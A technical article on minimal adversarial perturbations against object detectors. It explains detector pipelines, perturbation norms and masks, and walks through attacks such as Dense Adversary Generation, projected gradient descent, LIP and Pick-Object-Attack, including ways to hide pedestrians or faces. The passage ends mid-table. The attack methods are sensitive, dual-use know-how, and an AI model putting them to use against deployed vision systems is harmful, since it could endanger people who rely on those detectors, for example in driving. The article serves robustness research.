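# Choosing which pixels to change in minimal adversarial examples against object detectors

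## What is a minimal adversarial example against an object detector?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a neural network gives a wrong output. When the input is a photograph, the alteration is often too faint for a person to notice. Early research dealt mostly with classifiers, which assign a single label to a whole image. An object detector instead draws a rectangle around each object in the image and labels it. An adversarial example against a detector makes it miss an object, mislabel one, or report one that is not there.

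Attackers, and researchers who simulate attacks to test detectors, often want to change the image as little as possible. A "small" change can mean that few pixels change, that no pixel changes by much, or that a viewer sees no difference, and a change that is small in one of these ways may be large in another. Describing what an attack has achieved requires knowing what the detector computes, which pixels the attack may change, and what counts as a detector failure.

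### From thousands of candidates to a few boxes

For each object it reports, a detector outputs the four coordinates of a bounding box, a class such as "dog", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It selects these objects from a much longer list of candidate boxes. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real-time detector that can score 8,400 candidates per image. For an input of 640 × 640 pixels, there is one candidate for each cell in three grids over the image, which have 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells. Most of these boxes cover background and get scores near zero.

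Two filters reduce the number of candidate boxes. The first, a confidence threshold, discards every box that scores below a set value. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.25 in its attacks on driving footage. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes duplicates, because a detector tends to place several boxes on the same object. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it, NMS sorts the boxes by score, then deletes any box that overlaps too much with a higher-scored one. Intersection over union (IoU) measures this overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two 100 × 100 pixel boxes offset horizontally by 10 pixels share 9,000 of the 11,000 pixels they cover. Their IoU is 0.82, so a limit of 0.7 would remove the lower-scored box.

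Detectors differ in how they generate candidates. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known two-stage detector. In the first stage, a small network slides over a grid of image features, typically about 2,400 positions, and at each position scores nine reference boxes (anchors) of different sizes and shapes. From these roughly 21,600 anchors, it selects about 300 proposals, which are regions likely to contain an object of some kind. The second stage classifies each proposal and adjusts its box.

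One-stage detectors, including the YOLO family, skip the proposals. *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) introduced a detector that scores every class for every box in a fixed set in a single pass. The standard version produces 8,732 boxes per image before NMS, according to *Convolutional Neural Networks for Aerial Multi-Label Pedestrian Detection* (2018).

Transformer detectors produce far fewer candidates. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a model with a small fixed number of output slots. *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023) gives the number as 100 for COCO, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs with about seven objects per image. Each slot outputs either a box with a class or "no object". Training pairs every real object with exactly one slot and pushes the remaining slots towards "no object", so the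 model learns to avoid duplicates and needs no NMS.

The families have since come to overlap. YOLO26 is a convolutional one-stage detector, but its default output branch, which Jocher and colleagues trained with one-to-one matching, returns at most 300 detections without NMS. Users can instead choose a branch with 8,400 candidates and NMS, which is usually slightly more accurate. An attacker may therefore face a different target depending on which branch a user runs.

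### Removing, relabelling and inventing objects

Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, follow an earlier attack framework and distinguish vanishing, mislabelling and fabrication attacks. *ODPure* (2026) defines the same failures more formally. It studies backdoors, which an attacker plants during training, but its definitions also apply to adversarial examples. If a detection is a pair (b, l) of box and label, vanishing means that the detector no longer outputs the pair, mislabelling means that it keeps b but changes l, and fabrication means that it adds a pair for a region with no object. An attacker may want the fabricated boxes themselves or a side effect of them. For example, Gu and colleagues raise the number of detections in one street scene from 7 to 40 to overload the software that tracks objects from frame to frame.

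Removal shows best why a detector is a harder target than a classifier. Suppose three heavily overlapping candidates cover a dog, with scores of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.60. NMS keeps the first and deletes the others, and the user sees one box. Now an attacker pushes the 0.92 down to 0.05. NMS has nothing left to delete the 0.85 box with, so that box appears in the output and the dog is still there. Let C be the set of candidates that cover the dog, s_i the "dog" score of candidate i on the altered image, and τ the confidence threshold. The dog disappears only if

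s_i < τ for every i in C.

SSD has spare candidates because Liu and colleagues train it to count every default box with an overlap above 0.5 as a match for the object, which lets the network score several overlapping boxes highly. A classifier has no spare candidates because it makes one decision about the whole image, so an untargeted attack succeeds as soon as any wrong class scores highest.

An attack on a two-stage detector can fail if it targets only the boxes proposed for the original image, because the altered image yields new proposals, which the detector may classify correctly. An image of K pixels has on the order of K² possible boxes, far too many to attack one by one. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) presents Dense Adversary Generation, which attacks a denser set of about 3,000 proposals per image instead of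 300, so that most plausible boxes lie within a few pixels of one already attacked.

Relabelling, like removal, requires the attacker to deal with every candidate that scores high for the old class, since any one left unchanged can put the old label back in the output. Invention is easier in this respect because it needs only one candidate above the threshold. DETR is a less clear case. Training matches each object to one slot, but another slot could detect the object once an attack has suppressed the first, so an attacker cannot safely ignore the other 99 slots.

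Detectors are still vulnerable. The usual score for a detector, mean average precision (mAP), combines how many objects it finds with how many of its detections are correct, averaged over classes, on a scale from 0 to 100. The attack in *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) cut DETR's mAP on COCO from 42.1 to 0.97 in ten optimisation steps, without changing any colour value by more than 8 levels out of 255. It targets the encoder, the part of the network whose output every slot uses. Candidates that share features can fail together, which is probably why an attacker can still meet so many conditions at once.

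### Masks and measures of size

Let x be the clean image, an array of height × width × 3 colour values between 0 and 1. The altered image is

x' = x + M ⊙ δ

Here δ is the perturbation, an array of the same shape as x. M is the mask, which is 1 where a pixel may change and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, with each mask value applied to all three colours of its pixel. Every value of x' must stay between 0 and 1.

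The mask determines the perturbation space, the set of changes an attack may make. A whole-image attack has M equal to 1 everywhere. A box-confined attack has M equal to 1 only inside the bounding boxes of objects. On a 640 × 640 image with one box of 100 × 200 pixels, that leaves 20,000 of 409,600 pixels, just under 5%. A sparse attack tries to change few pixels, anywhere in the image, so it also has to find M. Gu and colleagues perturb the whole street scene but mask out the grey padding that preprocessing adds around it, because nobody could alter that padding by changing what a real camera sees.

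A mask only marks which pixels may change, so δ may be zero at a pixel where M is 1. The size of the actual change is measured separately, commonly in one of three ways. L0 counts the changed pixels. L2 is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the largest single change. The table applies these measures to three perturbations of a four-pixel grey image, in intensity levels out of 255.

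| Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 8, 8, 8, 8 | 4 | 16 | **8** |
| B: 0, 24, 0, 0 | **1** | 24 | 24 |
| C: 10, 10, 0, 0 | 2 | **14.1** | 10 |

Each of the three is the smallest by one measure and by no other. The differences are much larger in real images. Lébé and colleagues illustrate their work with an attack under an L2 budget of 2, on colour values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over a 300 × 300 colour image, that budget shifts every value by about one intensity level, which nobody would see. The same budget is also enough to turn one pixel from black to white, with a little left over.

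The size of a perturbation also doesn't reliably indicate how much it harms a detector. In tests by Jayasundara and colleagues, random noise within the limit of 8 levels left DETR at 39.9 mAP, while their optimised perturbation within the same limit left it at 0.97.

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, estimates how different two images look. It runs both through a neural network trained on images. At each position in a layer, it scales each image's features to unit length, squares the differences between them and adds up the squares, using weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. It then averages over positions and sums over several layers. Suppose the scaled features at one position are (0.6, 0.8) in the clean image and (0.8, 0.6) in the altered one, and both features have weight 0.5. That position contributes 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.04. Unlike the L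 measures, LPIPS depends on the clean image as well as δ, so the same δ can have different values on a clear sky and on foliage.

### Two optimisation problems

Write D for the detector and ‖·‖ for whichever L measure the attacker has chosen. A fixed-budget attack does as much damage as it can within a set size ε:

maximise damage(D(x + M ⊙ δ)) subject to ‖M ⊙ δ‖ ≤ ε

A minimum-norm attack turns this round. It fixes the failure and looks for the smallest perturbation that brings it about:

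minimise ‖M ⊙ δ‖ subject to D(x + M ⊙ δ) failing in the stated way

The standard method for the fixed-budget problem is projected gradient descent. Gu and colleagues compute how their objective responds to each colour value, move every value by 2/255 in the direction that improves the objective, clip the total change to the budget of 8/255, apply the mask, and repeat 40 times for YOLO detectors. This loop does not favour smaller perturbations, so it can use more of the budget than it needs to fool the detector.

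Minimum-norm attacks are harder to run because they must both find a working adversarial example and shrink its perturbation (*AttackBench*, 2024). One approach, the Carlini–Wagner attack, minimises the squared L2 size of the perturbation plus a penalty that stays positive until the model errs. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) applies this attack to a medical imaging model. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) describes another approach, which looks for a failure within a norm limit and then lowers the limit step by step.

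Neither gives the true minimum, so a published "minimal" perturbation is only the smallest that a solver found. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) stress in *Adversarial Frontiers* that each solver returns only an upper bound, and that two solvers, or two settings of one solver, may return different values for the same image.

Finding the smallest successful perturbation for each image takes extra effort, but it shows how a model fares at any budget, including budgets that nobody had in mind when running the attack. The choice of budget matters a good deal, at least for classifiers. When Scionis and colleagues varied it for defended classifiers on the small-image benchmark CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking. The detector attacks of Gu, Jayasundara and Lébé and their respective colleagues all use fixed budgets, while *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks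 on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) comes closer to the minimum-norm problem by adjusting the distortion to reach a chosen success rate.

### What "minimal" leaves open

Calling an adversarial example "minimal" leaves three parts of the minimum-norm problem unspecified. One is the norm, and the table shows that A, B and C can each be the smallest, depending on which norm is used.

The minimum can also depend on the mask, which determines the pixels an attack may change. If a whole-image attack and a box-confined attack aim at the same failure under the same norm, the whole-image attack can use every perturbation available to the box-confined one, so its true minimum is never larger. A perturbation may therefore be the smallest possible inside the box but larger than the smallest possible over the whole image.

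The last thing to define is what counts as a failure. For a classifier, any wrong label is a natural default, but a detector has no equivalent. The attack might have to remove the detection of one pedestrian or every detection in the image. Even for one pedestrian, success depends on the detector's confidence threshold. If the best remaining candidate scores 0.4, the attack succeeds at a threshold of 0.5 but fails at 0.25.

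In *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Halmosi and Jelasity (2023) address the same difficulty in segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, by looking for the smallest L-infinity perturbation that makes 90% of the labels wrong. On one image and an undefended network, they found a perturbation of size 0.0011 that made 99% of the labels wrong. That is about a quarter of one intensity level, so saving the image in the usual 8-bit format would normally round it away, and the minimum is different for an attacker who needs the perturbation to survive saving.

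A complete claim about a detector would be, for example, that a perturbation is the smallest L2 change, confined to the pedestrian's box, that lowers the score of every candidate for that pedestrian below 0.25.

### Access to the detector, and transfer

Solving either problem by gradient steps requires the detector's internals. An attacker who has them, weights and gradients included, works white-box, in the usage of *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022). A black-box attacker has only the outputs and must learn from trial images. Each run of the detector on one trial image is a query, and the number of queries is the usual measure of what a black-box attack costs. (Scionis and colleagues use the word for forward and backward passes in white-box attacks, so their counts are not comparable.)

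A black-box attacker can also build the perturbation on their own detector and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target detector. The results depend on how closely the two detectors are related. Jayasundara and colleagues tested transfer between DETR and DINO, a later transformer detector. Perturbations built on DETR lowered DINO's mAP from 49.2 to 12.2, and those built on DINO lowered DETR's from 42.1 to 12.4. Both drops are large, but the same perturbations did much more damage to the detector they were built on.

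The effect is weaker across families. The same authors list seven earlier attacks built on substitute models, and six of them left DETR between 12.7 and 28.6 mAP, even with budgets twice as large. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that perturbations carry over between detectors with related backbones, the parts that extract image features, though the effects vary by model.

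Minimal adversarial examples probably transfer less well to other detectors. A minimum-norm example lies only just past the point where one detector fails, so a second detector with slightly different scores may still report the object. To improve transfer, the Carlini–Wagner attack has a setting that requires the wrong answer to win by a margin, but Balli and colleagues note that this makes the perturbation larger.

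## Why does changing every pixel work against the goal of a minimal perturbation?

A whole-image attack that hides one pedestrian also changes the sky, the road and every parked car. Most of those changes seem unnecessary, and restricting the attack to the pedestrian's box would prevent them, but the resulting perturbation can be more visible and have a larger L2 norm than one that covers the whole image. The outcome depends largely on how the attack decides how much to change each pixel.

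### Dense Adversary Generation

Later work on detectors often compared its results with Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), the 2017 attack by Xie and colleagues. DAG has no mask, so M is 1 everywhere. It targets the proposals in its dense set that overlap a real object with an IoU above 0.1 and give that object's class a score above 0.1.

Each target then gets a wrong label to aim for. For every image, the attack draws a random reshuffling of the classes in which no class keeps its place. All the "dog" targets in one photograph might become "train", and all the "person" targets "sofa". The attack then repeats four steps:

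1. Run the detector on the current image and find the active targets, which are those it still classifies correctly.
2. For each active target, compute how fast the wrong class's score rises, and how fast the right class's score rises, as each colour value in the image increases. These rates are the gradients of the two scores.
3. Subtract the second gradient from the first and add up the results over all active targets. Call the sum r.
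4. Multiply r by 0.5/‖r‖∞, so that its largest entry is half an intensity level, and add it to the image.

In symbols, with f for a target's score before the detector converts it to a probability,

r = Σ over active targets t of [∇f_wrong(x', t) − ∇f_right(x', t)]

The attack stops when no active target remains, or after 150 iterations. Xie and colleagues tested it on four versions of Faster R-CNN using PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of photographs with 20 object classes. On two of the detectors, it took an average of 47 and 41 iterations. The detectors' mAP fell from between 58.7 and 72.1 on clean images to between 2.0 and 5.9. The pattern of the perturbation matters far more than its size. When the researchers shuffled its rows and columns, which moves the values without changing their size, the perturbation lowered mAP by less than half a point.

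The perturbations are very faint. Xie and colleagues report a "perceptibility" score, which is the L2 length divided by the square root of the number of pixels:

p = √(Σ‖r_k‖² / K)

Here K is the number of pixels and r_k holds the three colour changes at pixel k, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average ranged from 0.0015 to 0.0027 across the four detectors. That is a root-mean-square change of 0.2 to 0.4 intensity levels per colour value, so saving the image in 8-bit format would erase many of the changes.

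DAG gets this result without limiting the perturbation's size or taking any step to shrink it. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He et al., 2017) separates attacks that minimise the perturbation from attacks that only constrain it, and places DAG in neither group. DAG's perturbations stay small because each step is small and the attack stops as soon as it succeeds. Targets that the detector already misclassifies also drop out of the sum, so later steps add no perturbation for them.

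DAG is much slower than UEA, a network trained to produce perturbations in one pass. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, a 2018 paper, measured 9.3 seconds per image for DAG and 0.01 seconds for UEA. DAG's images also transferred poorly to SSD, a detector from another family, whose accuracy fell only from 0.68 to 0.64. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) measured a similar time for DAG, about 8 seconds, but also found a structural similarity of 0.999 between DAG's images and the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical. UEA, which changed nearly every pixel, scored 0.652.

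### Why sign steps change almost every pixel

DAG scales the gradient but keeps its proportions. Projected gradient descent under an L-infinity limit keeps only its sign. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) gives the update, which in the notation used here is

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇damage))

Here α is the step size, clip enforces the budget ε, and the sign function returns 1 for a positive entry and −1 for a negative one.

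Suppose the gradient at three colour values is 2, 1 and −0.1. A DAG step changes them by 0.5, 0.25 and −0.025 intensity levels, while a sign step of the same maximum size changes them by 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The sign step changes the third value as much as the first, although the third has only a twentieth of the influence on the detector. In a photograph, it also changes a patch of sky in the corner by that much, although the patch may have even less influence on a pedestrian's score.

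Changing every pixel isn't a flaw if L-infinity is the measure that matters. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the sign step as the best possible move against a linear function under a limit on the largest change. Once one value has moved by ε, moving all the others by ε adds nothing to the L-infinity size, and each of them helps a little. If there are n values and the average absolute gradient per value is a, the score moves by εan. A 640 × 480 colour image has 921,600 values, so tiny contributions can add up to a large change in the score.

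A few pixels change little or not at all. A value with a gradient of exactly zero doesn't move, a white pixel can't get brighter, and a value whose gradient keeps changing sign may end up near where it started. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) attacked an adversarially trained classifier on the small images of CIFAR-10, limiting the change to each value to 8/255. After seven sign steps, 86.9% of the values had changed by the full 8/255. With the unmodified gradient, 59.1% had, and a considerable number hadn't changed at all.

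The sign version was the stronger attack, leaving the classifier with 43.2% accuracy, compared with 44.5% for the other version. But pushing more values to the limit doesn't by itself make an attack stronger. Yang and colleagues also tried a version that uses the full gradient and keeps a running total that can go past the limit, clipping only the copy that it adds to the image. It left 70.6% of the values at the limit, fewer than the sign version did, and brought accuracy slightly lower, to 42.9%.

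### The same step on a whole image and in a box

Take a 640 × 480 image and change every colour channel of every pixel by 4/255. The change alters 307,200 pixels, and its L2 length is

(4/255) × √(3 × 307,200) ≈ 15.1

Now make the same change only inside a 100 × 100 box. It alters 10,000 pixels, or 3.3% of the image, and its length is

(4/255) × √(3 × 10,000) ≈ 2.7

The L-infinity size is 4/255 in both cases, but the L2 length falls by a factor of 5.5 because it grows with the square root of the number of changed values.

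This compares the sizes of two perturbations and doesn't show that the smaller one still fools the detector. If the changes outside the box contributed a lot to fooling the detector, the attacker would have to make larger changes inside the box to compensate for leaving them out.

DAG's results limit what the comparison shows, because a perturbation can cover the whole image and still be short. At DAG's reported perceptibility, a perturbation over a whole 640 × 480 image would have an L2 length of about 0.8 to 1.5, which is shorter than the 4/255 change inside the box. The long perturbation in the example is long because it changes every value by a full step.

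### A larger mask cannot raise the minimum

For a given failure and measure of size, a whole-image attack can use every box-confined perturbation, so its true minimum is never larger. Writing m(S) for the smallest size that works when the attacker may change only the pixels in S,

if S ⊆ T, then m(T) ≤ m(S)

The argument uses nothing about how detectors work. It holds for L2 and L-infinity, and equally for L0 and LPIPS.

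The gradient determines how much the minimum perturbation grows when the attacker can change only some of the pixels. If we treat a single detection score as linear near the clean image, a perturbation δ changes it by g·δ, where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixel values. The attacker wants to lower the score by m while changing only the pixels in a set S, and g_S is the part of g that belongs to those pixels.

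For L2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that no perturbation inside S can lower the score by more than ‖g_S‖₂ times its own length. The least length is therefore

m / ‖g_S‖₂

and the attacker reaches it by changing each value in proportion to its gradient, with δ = −m g_S / ‖g_S‖₂². For L-infinity, a perturbation whose largest change is ε can lower the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which is ‖g_S‖₁. The least size is

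m / ‖g_S‖₁

This time the attacker reaches it by changing every allowed value by the same amount, in the direction of the sign. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derives both formulas for classifiers, where the attacker may change any pixel in the image.

Suppose the box holds 81% of the squared gradient norm. Then ‖g_S‖₂ is √0.81 = 0.9 of its whole-image value, so the minimum L2 norm of the perturbation is 1/0.9 times as large, an increase of about 11%. An attacker may well accept that increase to leave 97% of the image unchanged.

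Minimising L0, the number of changed pixels, requires a limit on how much each pixel can change. Without one, under a linear model, the attacker could reach any score by changing a single pixel enough. If each colour value can change by at most c, a pixel can lower the score by at most c times the sum of its three absolute gradient entries. The attacker sorts the pixels by this amount, largest first, and changes them in order until the total reduction reaches m. This uses the fewest pixels possible, because no other set of the same size can lower the score more. If a pixel is too close to black or white to change by the full c, the attacker counts only the change that is possible.

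A grey image of six pixels shows all three calculations. Let the score fall by 0.007, 0.004 and 0.004 per intensity level at the three pixels in the box, and by 0.003, 0.003 and 0.001 at the three outside. The attacker needs a fall of 0.09, say from 0.33 to just under a threshold of 0.25. Ignoring the rounding to whole levels:

- The least L2 is 9 levels with the whole image and 10 with the box.
- The least L-infinity is 4.1 levels with the whole image and 6 with the box, a rise of 47%.
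- With a cap of 10 levels, the best pixel contributes 0.07 and the next 0.04, so two pixels are enough. Both lie in the box, and confinement costs nothing.

Leaving the pixels outside a box unchanged increases the required L-infinity norm by a larger factor than the L2 norm. The region outside the box usually contains many small gradient entries, which add up in ‖g‖₁ but contribute little to ‖g‖₂ because they are squared.

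### How much the box costs on a full-size image

The same formulas show when it is fair to compare the 15.1 and 2.7 from the earlier example. Each perturbation in the table lowers the linearised score by as much as the whole-image sign perturbation of 4/255 does. The whole-image perturbation has an L2 length of 15.1 in every row. The rows differ in how the gradient is divided between the 100 × 100 box and the rest of the image, and within each region the gradient has the same magnitude everywhere.

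| Where the gradient lies | L2 with the box | Least L2 with the whole image | L-infinity with the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the whole image | 83.5 | 15.1 | 123/255 |
| 81% of the squared norm in the box | 9.9 | 8.9 | 14.6/255 |
| Almost entirely in the box | 2.7 | 2.7 | 4/255 |

In the last row, confining the attack to the box helps, as its supporters expect. The confined attack has the same step size and effect as the attack on every pixel, but its perturbation is 5.5 times shorter. In the first row, confinement works very badly because the attacker would have to change each colour value in the box by nearly half its range. A linear model probably wouldn't hold for changes that large anyway.

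When an attacker takes sign steps over the whole image, using a mask to limit the steps to the box shortens the perturbation from 15.1 to 9.9. Changing the whole image, but making each change proportional to the gradient, shortens it to 8.9. The mask therefore helped because it avoided full steps at thousands of pixels with weak gradients, which can also be done without a mask. The mask also raised the largest single change from 4/255 to 14.6/255.

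Theoretical results for classifiers are similar to the first row. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that limiting an attacker to k random directions out of d makes the least L2 perturbation for a linear classifier longer by a factor of about √(d/k), with high probability, once k is reasonably large. With 1% of the directions, the perturbation becomes about 10 times longer, which they note might still be hard to see. They extended the result to classifiers whose decision boundaries curve only slightly, and it matched their measurements on deep networks well. Random directions mix all the pixels, so they aren't equivalent to a box, but if the gradient is evenly spread, the box gives the same factor, √30.7 or about 5.5. An attacker who places the box on the object hopes for a smaller increase, because the gradient should be stronger there.

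A real detector isn't linear, so the gradient of its score changes as the image changes. DeepFool deals with this in classifiers by treating the network as linear at the current image, taking the shortest L2 step to the estimated boundary, and repeating from the new image until the label changes. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with a single sign step, using no mask for either. The sign perturbation was about 5 times longer in L2 on a small network for handwritten digits, and about 25 times longer on GoogLeNet, a classifier for everyday photographs.

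Part of that gap arises because the comparison used one step size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, so easy images received a much larger change than necessary. Using only the gradient's sign may lengthen the perturbation far less than the gap suggests. If the gradient entries follow a bell curve, the sign perturbation is only about 25% longer than the shortest one under the linear formulas. The difference grows when a few pixels hold most of the gradient, as in the last row of the table.

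Removing an object from a detector's output requires lowering the score of every candidate that covers it, and each candidate i has its own gradient g_i and required fall m_i. The smallest L2 norm that achieves this is at least the largest m_i/‖g_i,S‖₂, and it can be larger if the gradients point in different directions. A box that holds 81% of the squared gradient norm for one candidate may hold less for another, so the 11% figure applies only to a single score. The argument about larger masks still holds because it does not depend on the number of scores.

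### What a restriction does reduce

Changing every pixel gives the largest possible L0, which is the number of pixels changed. An attack that is allowed to change every pixel can still end up changing few. *σ-zero* (2024) presents such an attack, which searches for the smallest L0 perturbation. Because a count has no useful gradient, the attack replaces L0 with a smooth approximation and, at each iteration, sets the least relevant changes back to zero. Restricting changes to a box guarantees that L0 is no larger than the number of pixels inside it, but an attack may need to change only a small fraction of them.

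A low L0 norm limits how many pixels change but not where they are, so a hundred changed pixels can sit in one corner or be scattered over the whole image. A mask confines them to one region. An attacker who controls only part of a scene, such as a pedestrian's coat, can't use a perturbation that also changes the sky, even if its L2 norm is smaller.

Another reason to leave some pixels unchanged is that changing them can affect the detection of other objects. If h is the gradient of a parked car's score, a perturbation δ aimed at the pedestrian also changes the car's score by about h·δ, and the minimum-norm problem for the pedestrian doesn't limit this change. Such side effects can reveal an attack, which is partly why *Pick-Object-Attack* (Mohamad Nezami, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2020) changes only pixels inside the boxes of the object type it targets. This mask removes only the contribution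 of pixels outside the boxes, and the car's score may also depend on some of the pixels inside. An attacker could address the side effects directly by requiring every other detection to stay the same, but this extra constraint may increase the minimum norm and can't reduce it.

A mask also makes sense when a fixed-budget attack uses its full budget on every pixel it may change. With sign steps, the final L2 length is close to ε√(3k) when the attacker may change k pixels, so reducing k almost automatically shortens the perturbation.

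Other methods can provide the same benefit. DAG stops once it has succeeded. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, 2025) describes an attack that learns which regions of the image are vulnerable and concentrates the perturbation there. Such an attack can find useful pixels outside a box, which a fixed mask would exclude. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) develops a black-box attack on small sets of pixels and reports L0, L1 (the sum of the absolute changes), L2 and LPIPS together, so a reader can see whether improving one measure made another worse.

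None of these reasons applies to an attacker who wants the exact L2 or L-infinity minimum for one stated failure. That attacker should allow every pixel to change and let the optimisation set the size of each change. Real solvers can still do worse with more freedom, because they stop early or converge to a poor solution. If a solver finds a smaller perturbation with a mask than without one, the unmasked run has missed its minimum, because the smaller perturbation is also allowed without the mask.

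## How is a perturbation confined to the boxes around objects?

An attacker usually confines a perturbation by multiplying every step of the attack by a mask. The attacker chooses which objects the mask covers, how far it extends around them, and whether it stays the same throughout the attack or changes with the detector's output.

### Perturbing only the stop sign or the face

Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, attacked Faster R-CNN on photographs of a stop sign and a face. They attacked each photograph twice, once changing the whole image and once changing only the object. Small changes to the whole image made the detector miss the stop sign, while small changes to the sign alone made it detect a vase. Both attacks on the face photograph hid the face from the detector, but the attack confined to the face needed slightly larger changes.

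The face result fits the rule that a smaller mask can't lower the minimum perturbation, but it is weak evidence because it comes from one photograph. The two attacks on the stop sign caused different failures, so they don't show how much more perturbation confinement requires for either failure. Lu and colleagues had raised the face detector's confidence threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 because it reported faces too readily, and the higher threshold made the face easier to hide with either attack.

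They then looked for a single pattern that would hide a stop sign throughout a video. They stored the pattern as a flat picture of the sign and projected it into each frame, so the perturbation always stayed within the sign. Making the pattern work at many distances and angles took large, obvious changes. Penalizing its L2 distance from the original sign altered the pattern a great deal but didn't make the perturbation small.

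### When one face's perturbation disrupts another's

Attackers may also confine perturbations because attacks on several objects in one image can interfere with each other. *Using LIP to Gloss Over Faces in Single-Stage Face Detection Networks* (Yang, Wiliem and colleagues, 2017) tested an attack on HR, a face detector that combines 25 detectors for faces of different sizes. The researchers pasted copies of a 30 × 30 pixel face into a blank image, 40 pixels apart, and attacked the whole image with sign steps. The attack always succeeded when the image contained one face, but removed only 18.3% of the faces when it contained 81.

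Yang and colleagues attribute this to interference. Each step of the whole-image attack adds up the gradients for all the faces. The gradient for one face is strongest near that face and fades with distance, but it still reaches neighbouring faces. Suppose the attack on face A pushes one of A's pixels darker with a strength of 0.3, while the attacks on three neighbouring faces each push it brighter with a strength of 0.15. The net push is 0.15 towards brighter, so a sign step brightens the pixel by the full step size, which makes face A easier to detect.

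Their method, Localized Instance Perturbation (LIP), computes the gradient for each face separately, sets it to zero outside a region around that face, and only then adds up the results. If L_i is the loss for face i and C_i is the mask for its region, each step is

α · sign(Σ C_i ⊙ ∇L_i)

LIP confines each face's perturbation to the effective receptive field rather than the face's bounding box. This field is the part of the image that has most of the influence on the detector's output at the centre of the face. Yang and colleagues averaged this influence over several faces and chose a square that holds 90% of it, measuring 80 × 80 pixels for small faces and 140 × 140 for large ones. The smaller square has about seven times the area of a 30 × 30 face, so LIP may change a good deal of background.

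LIP crops only the perturbation, so the detector still processes the whole image when the attack computes its gradients. Yang and colleagues found that a gradient computed from a cropped image lacks information about the context.

Without cropping, the attack removed 53.9% of the faces that HR had detected in FDDB, a benchmark of 2,845 photographs with 5,171 faces. LIP, which uses cropping, removed 94.6%. A simpler version that crops the sum of all the gradients removed 94.9%, so cropping accounts for the whole improvement on FDDB.

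Computing the gradients separately helps more in crowds. On the synthetic images with 81 faces, the simpler version removed 51% of the faces, while a variant of LIP that attacks only one proposal per face removed more than 90%. On WIDER FACE, a harder benchmark with many crowd scenes, the uncropped attack removed 40.6% of the most difficult faces, the simpler version 62.1% and LIP 69.5%.

All these attacks had 40 steps and a limit of 20 intensity levels, so the perturbations found by the others were also available to the uncropped attack, but it failed to find them. Sign steps partly explain this failure. In a smaller grid of faces, widening the gaps from 40 to 80 pixels raised the success rate of the unmasked sign attack only from 34% to 37.5%. The same change raised the success rate of an unmasked attack with steps proportional to the gradient from 67.5% to 99.7%, probably because the weak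 tails of gradients from distant faces then cause only weak changes.

### A fixed mask over one class of object

LIP tries to hide every face. Pick-Object-Attack, by Mohamad Nezami and colleagues, relabels all objects of one class and tries to leave the rest of the detector's output unchanged. It attacks a Faster R-CNN trained on Visual Genome, a dataset with 1,600 object classes.

The attack first runs the detector on the clean image and picks a class, such as "sheep". The mask covers every box with that label and stays the same until the attack ends. Each step then works as follows:

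1. Resize the current image so that its shorter side is 600 pixels, as the detector requires, and run the detector.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the boxes with the chosen label.
3. Multiply the gradient by a step size of 10,000 and resize it to match the original image.
4. Multiply the result by the mask and use it to update the image.

There are two losses. Let p_a(c) be the probability that box a gives to class c. To get rid of the label "sheep" without choosing a replacement, the attack increases

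L = −Σ log p_a(sheep)

To turn the sheep into cats, it decreases

L = −Σ log p_a(cat)

Both sums run over the boxes under attack, but the two losses start with gradients of different sizes. For a single box, the gradient of −log p with respect to the class's raw score has size 1 − p. If the detector initially gives "sheep" a probability of 99%, the untargeted loss has a gradient of size only 0.01, while the targeted loss has one of nearly 1 because the probability of "cat" is close to zero. The untargeted attack has an easier goal, however, since any other label will do.

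An untargeted attack succeeds when no box has the old label. A targeted attack must also produce at least one box with the new label. If the old label is gone but the new one hasn't appeared, the attack continues on the box with the highest probability for the new class among those that overlap the mask. Both versions stop after 60 steps.

Mohamad Nezami and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 images. For the targeted version, they randomly chose ten new labels per image. They attacked either the class of the detector's most confident detection or the class with the most boxes. They also ran a whole-image attack on all objects at once.

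| Attack | Success | mAP outside the mask | Caption overlap (BLEU-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, most confident class | 98.4% | 95.5 | 70.4 |
| Untargeted, most frequent class | 95.3% | 94.2 | 63.3 |
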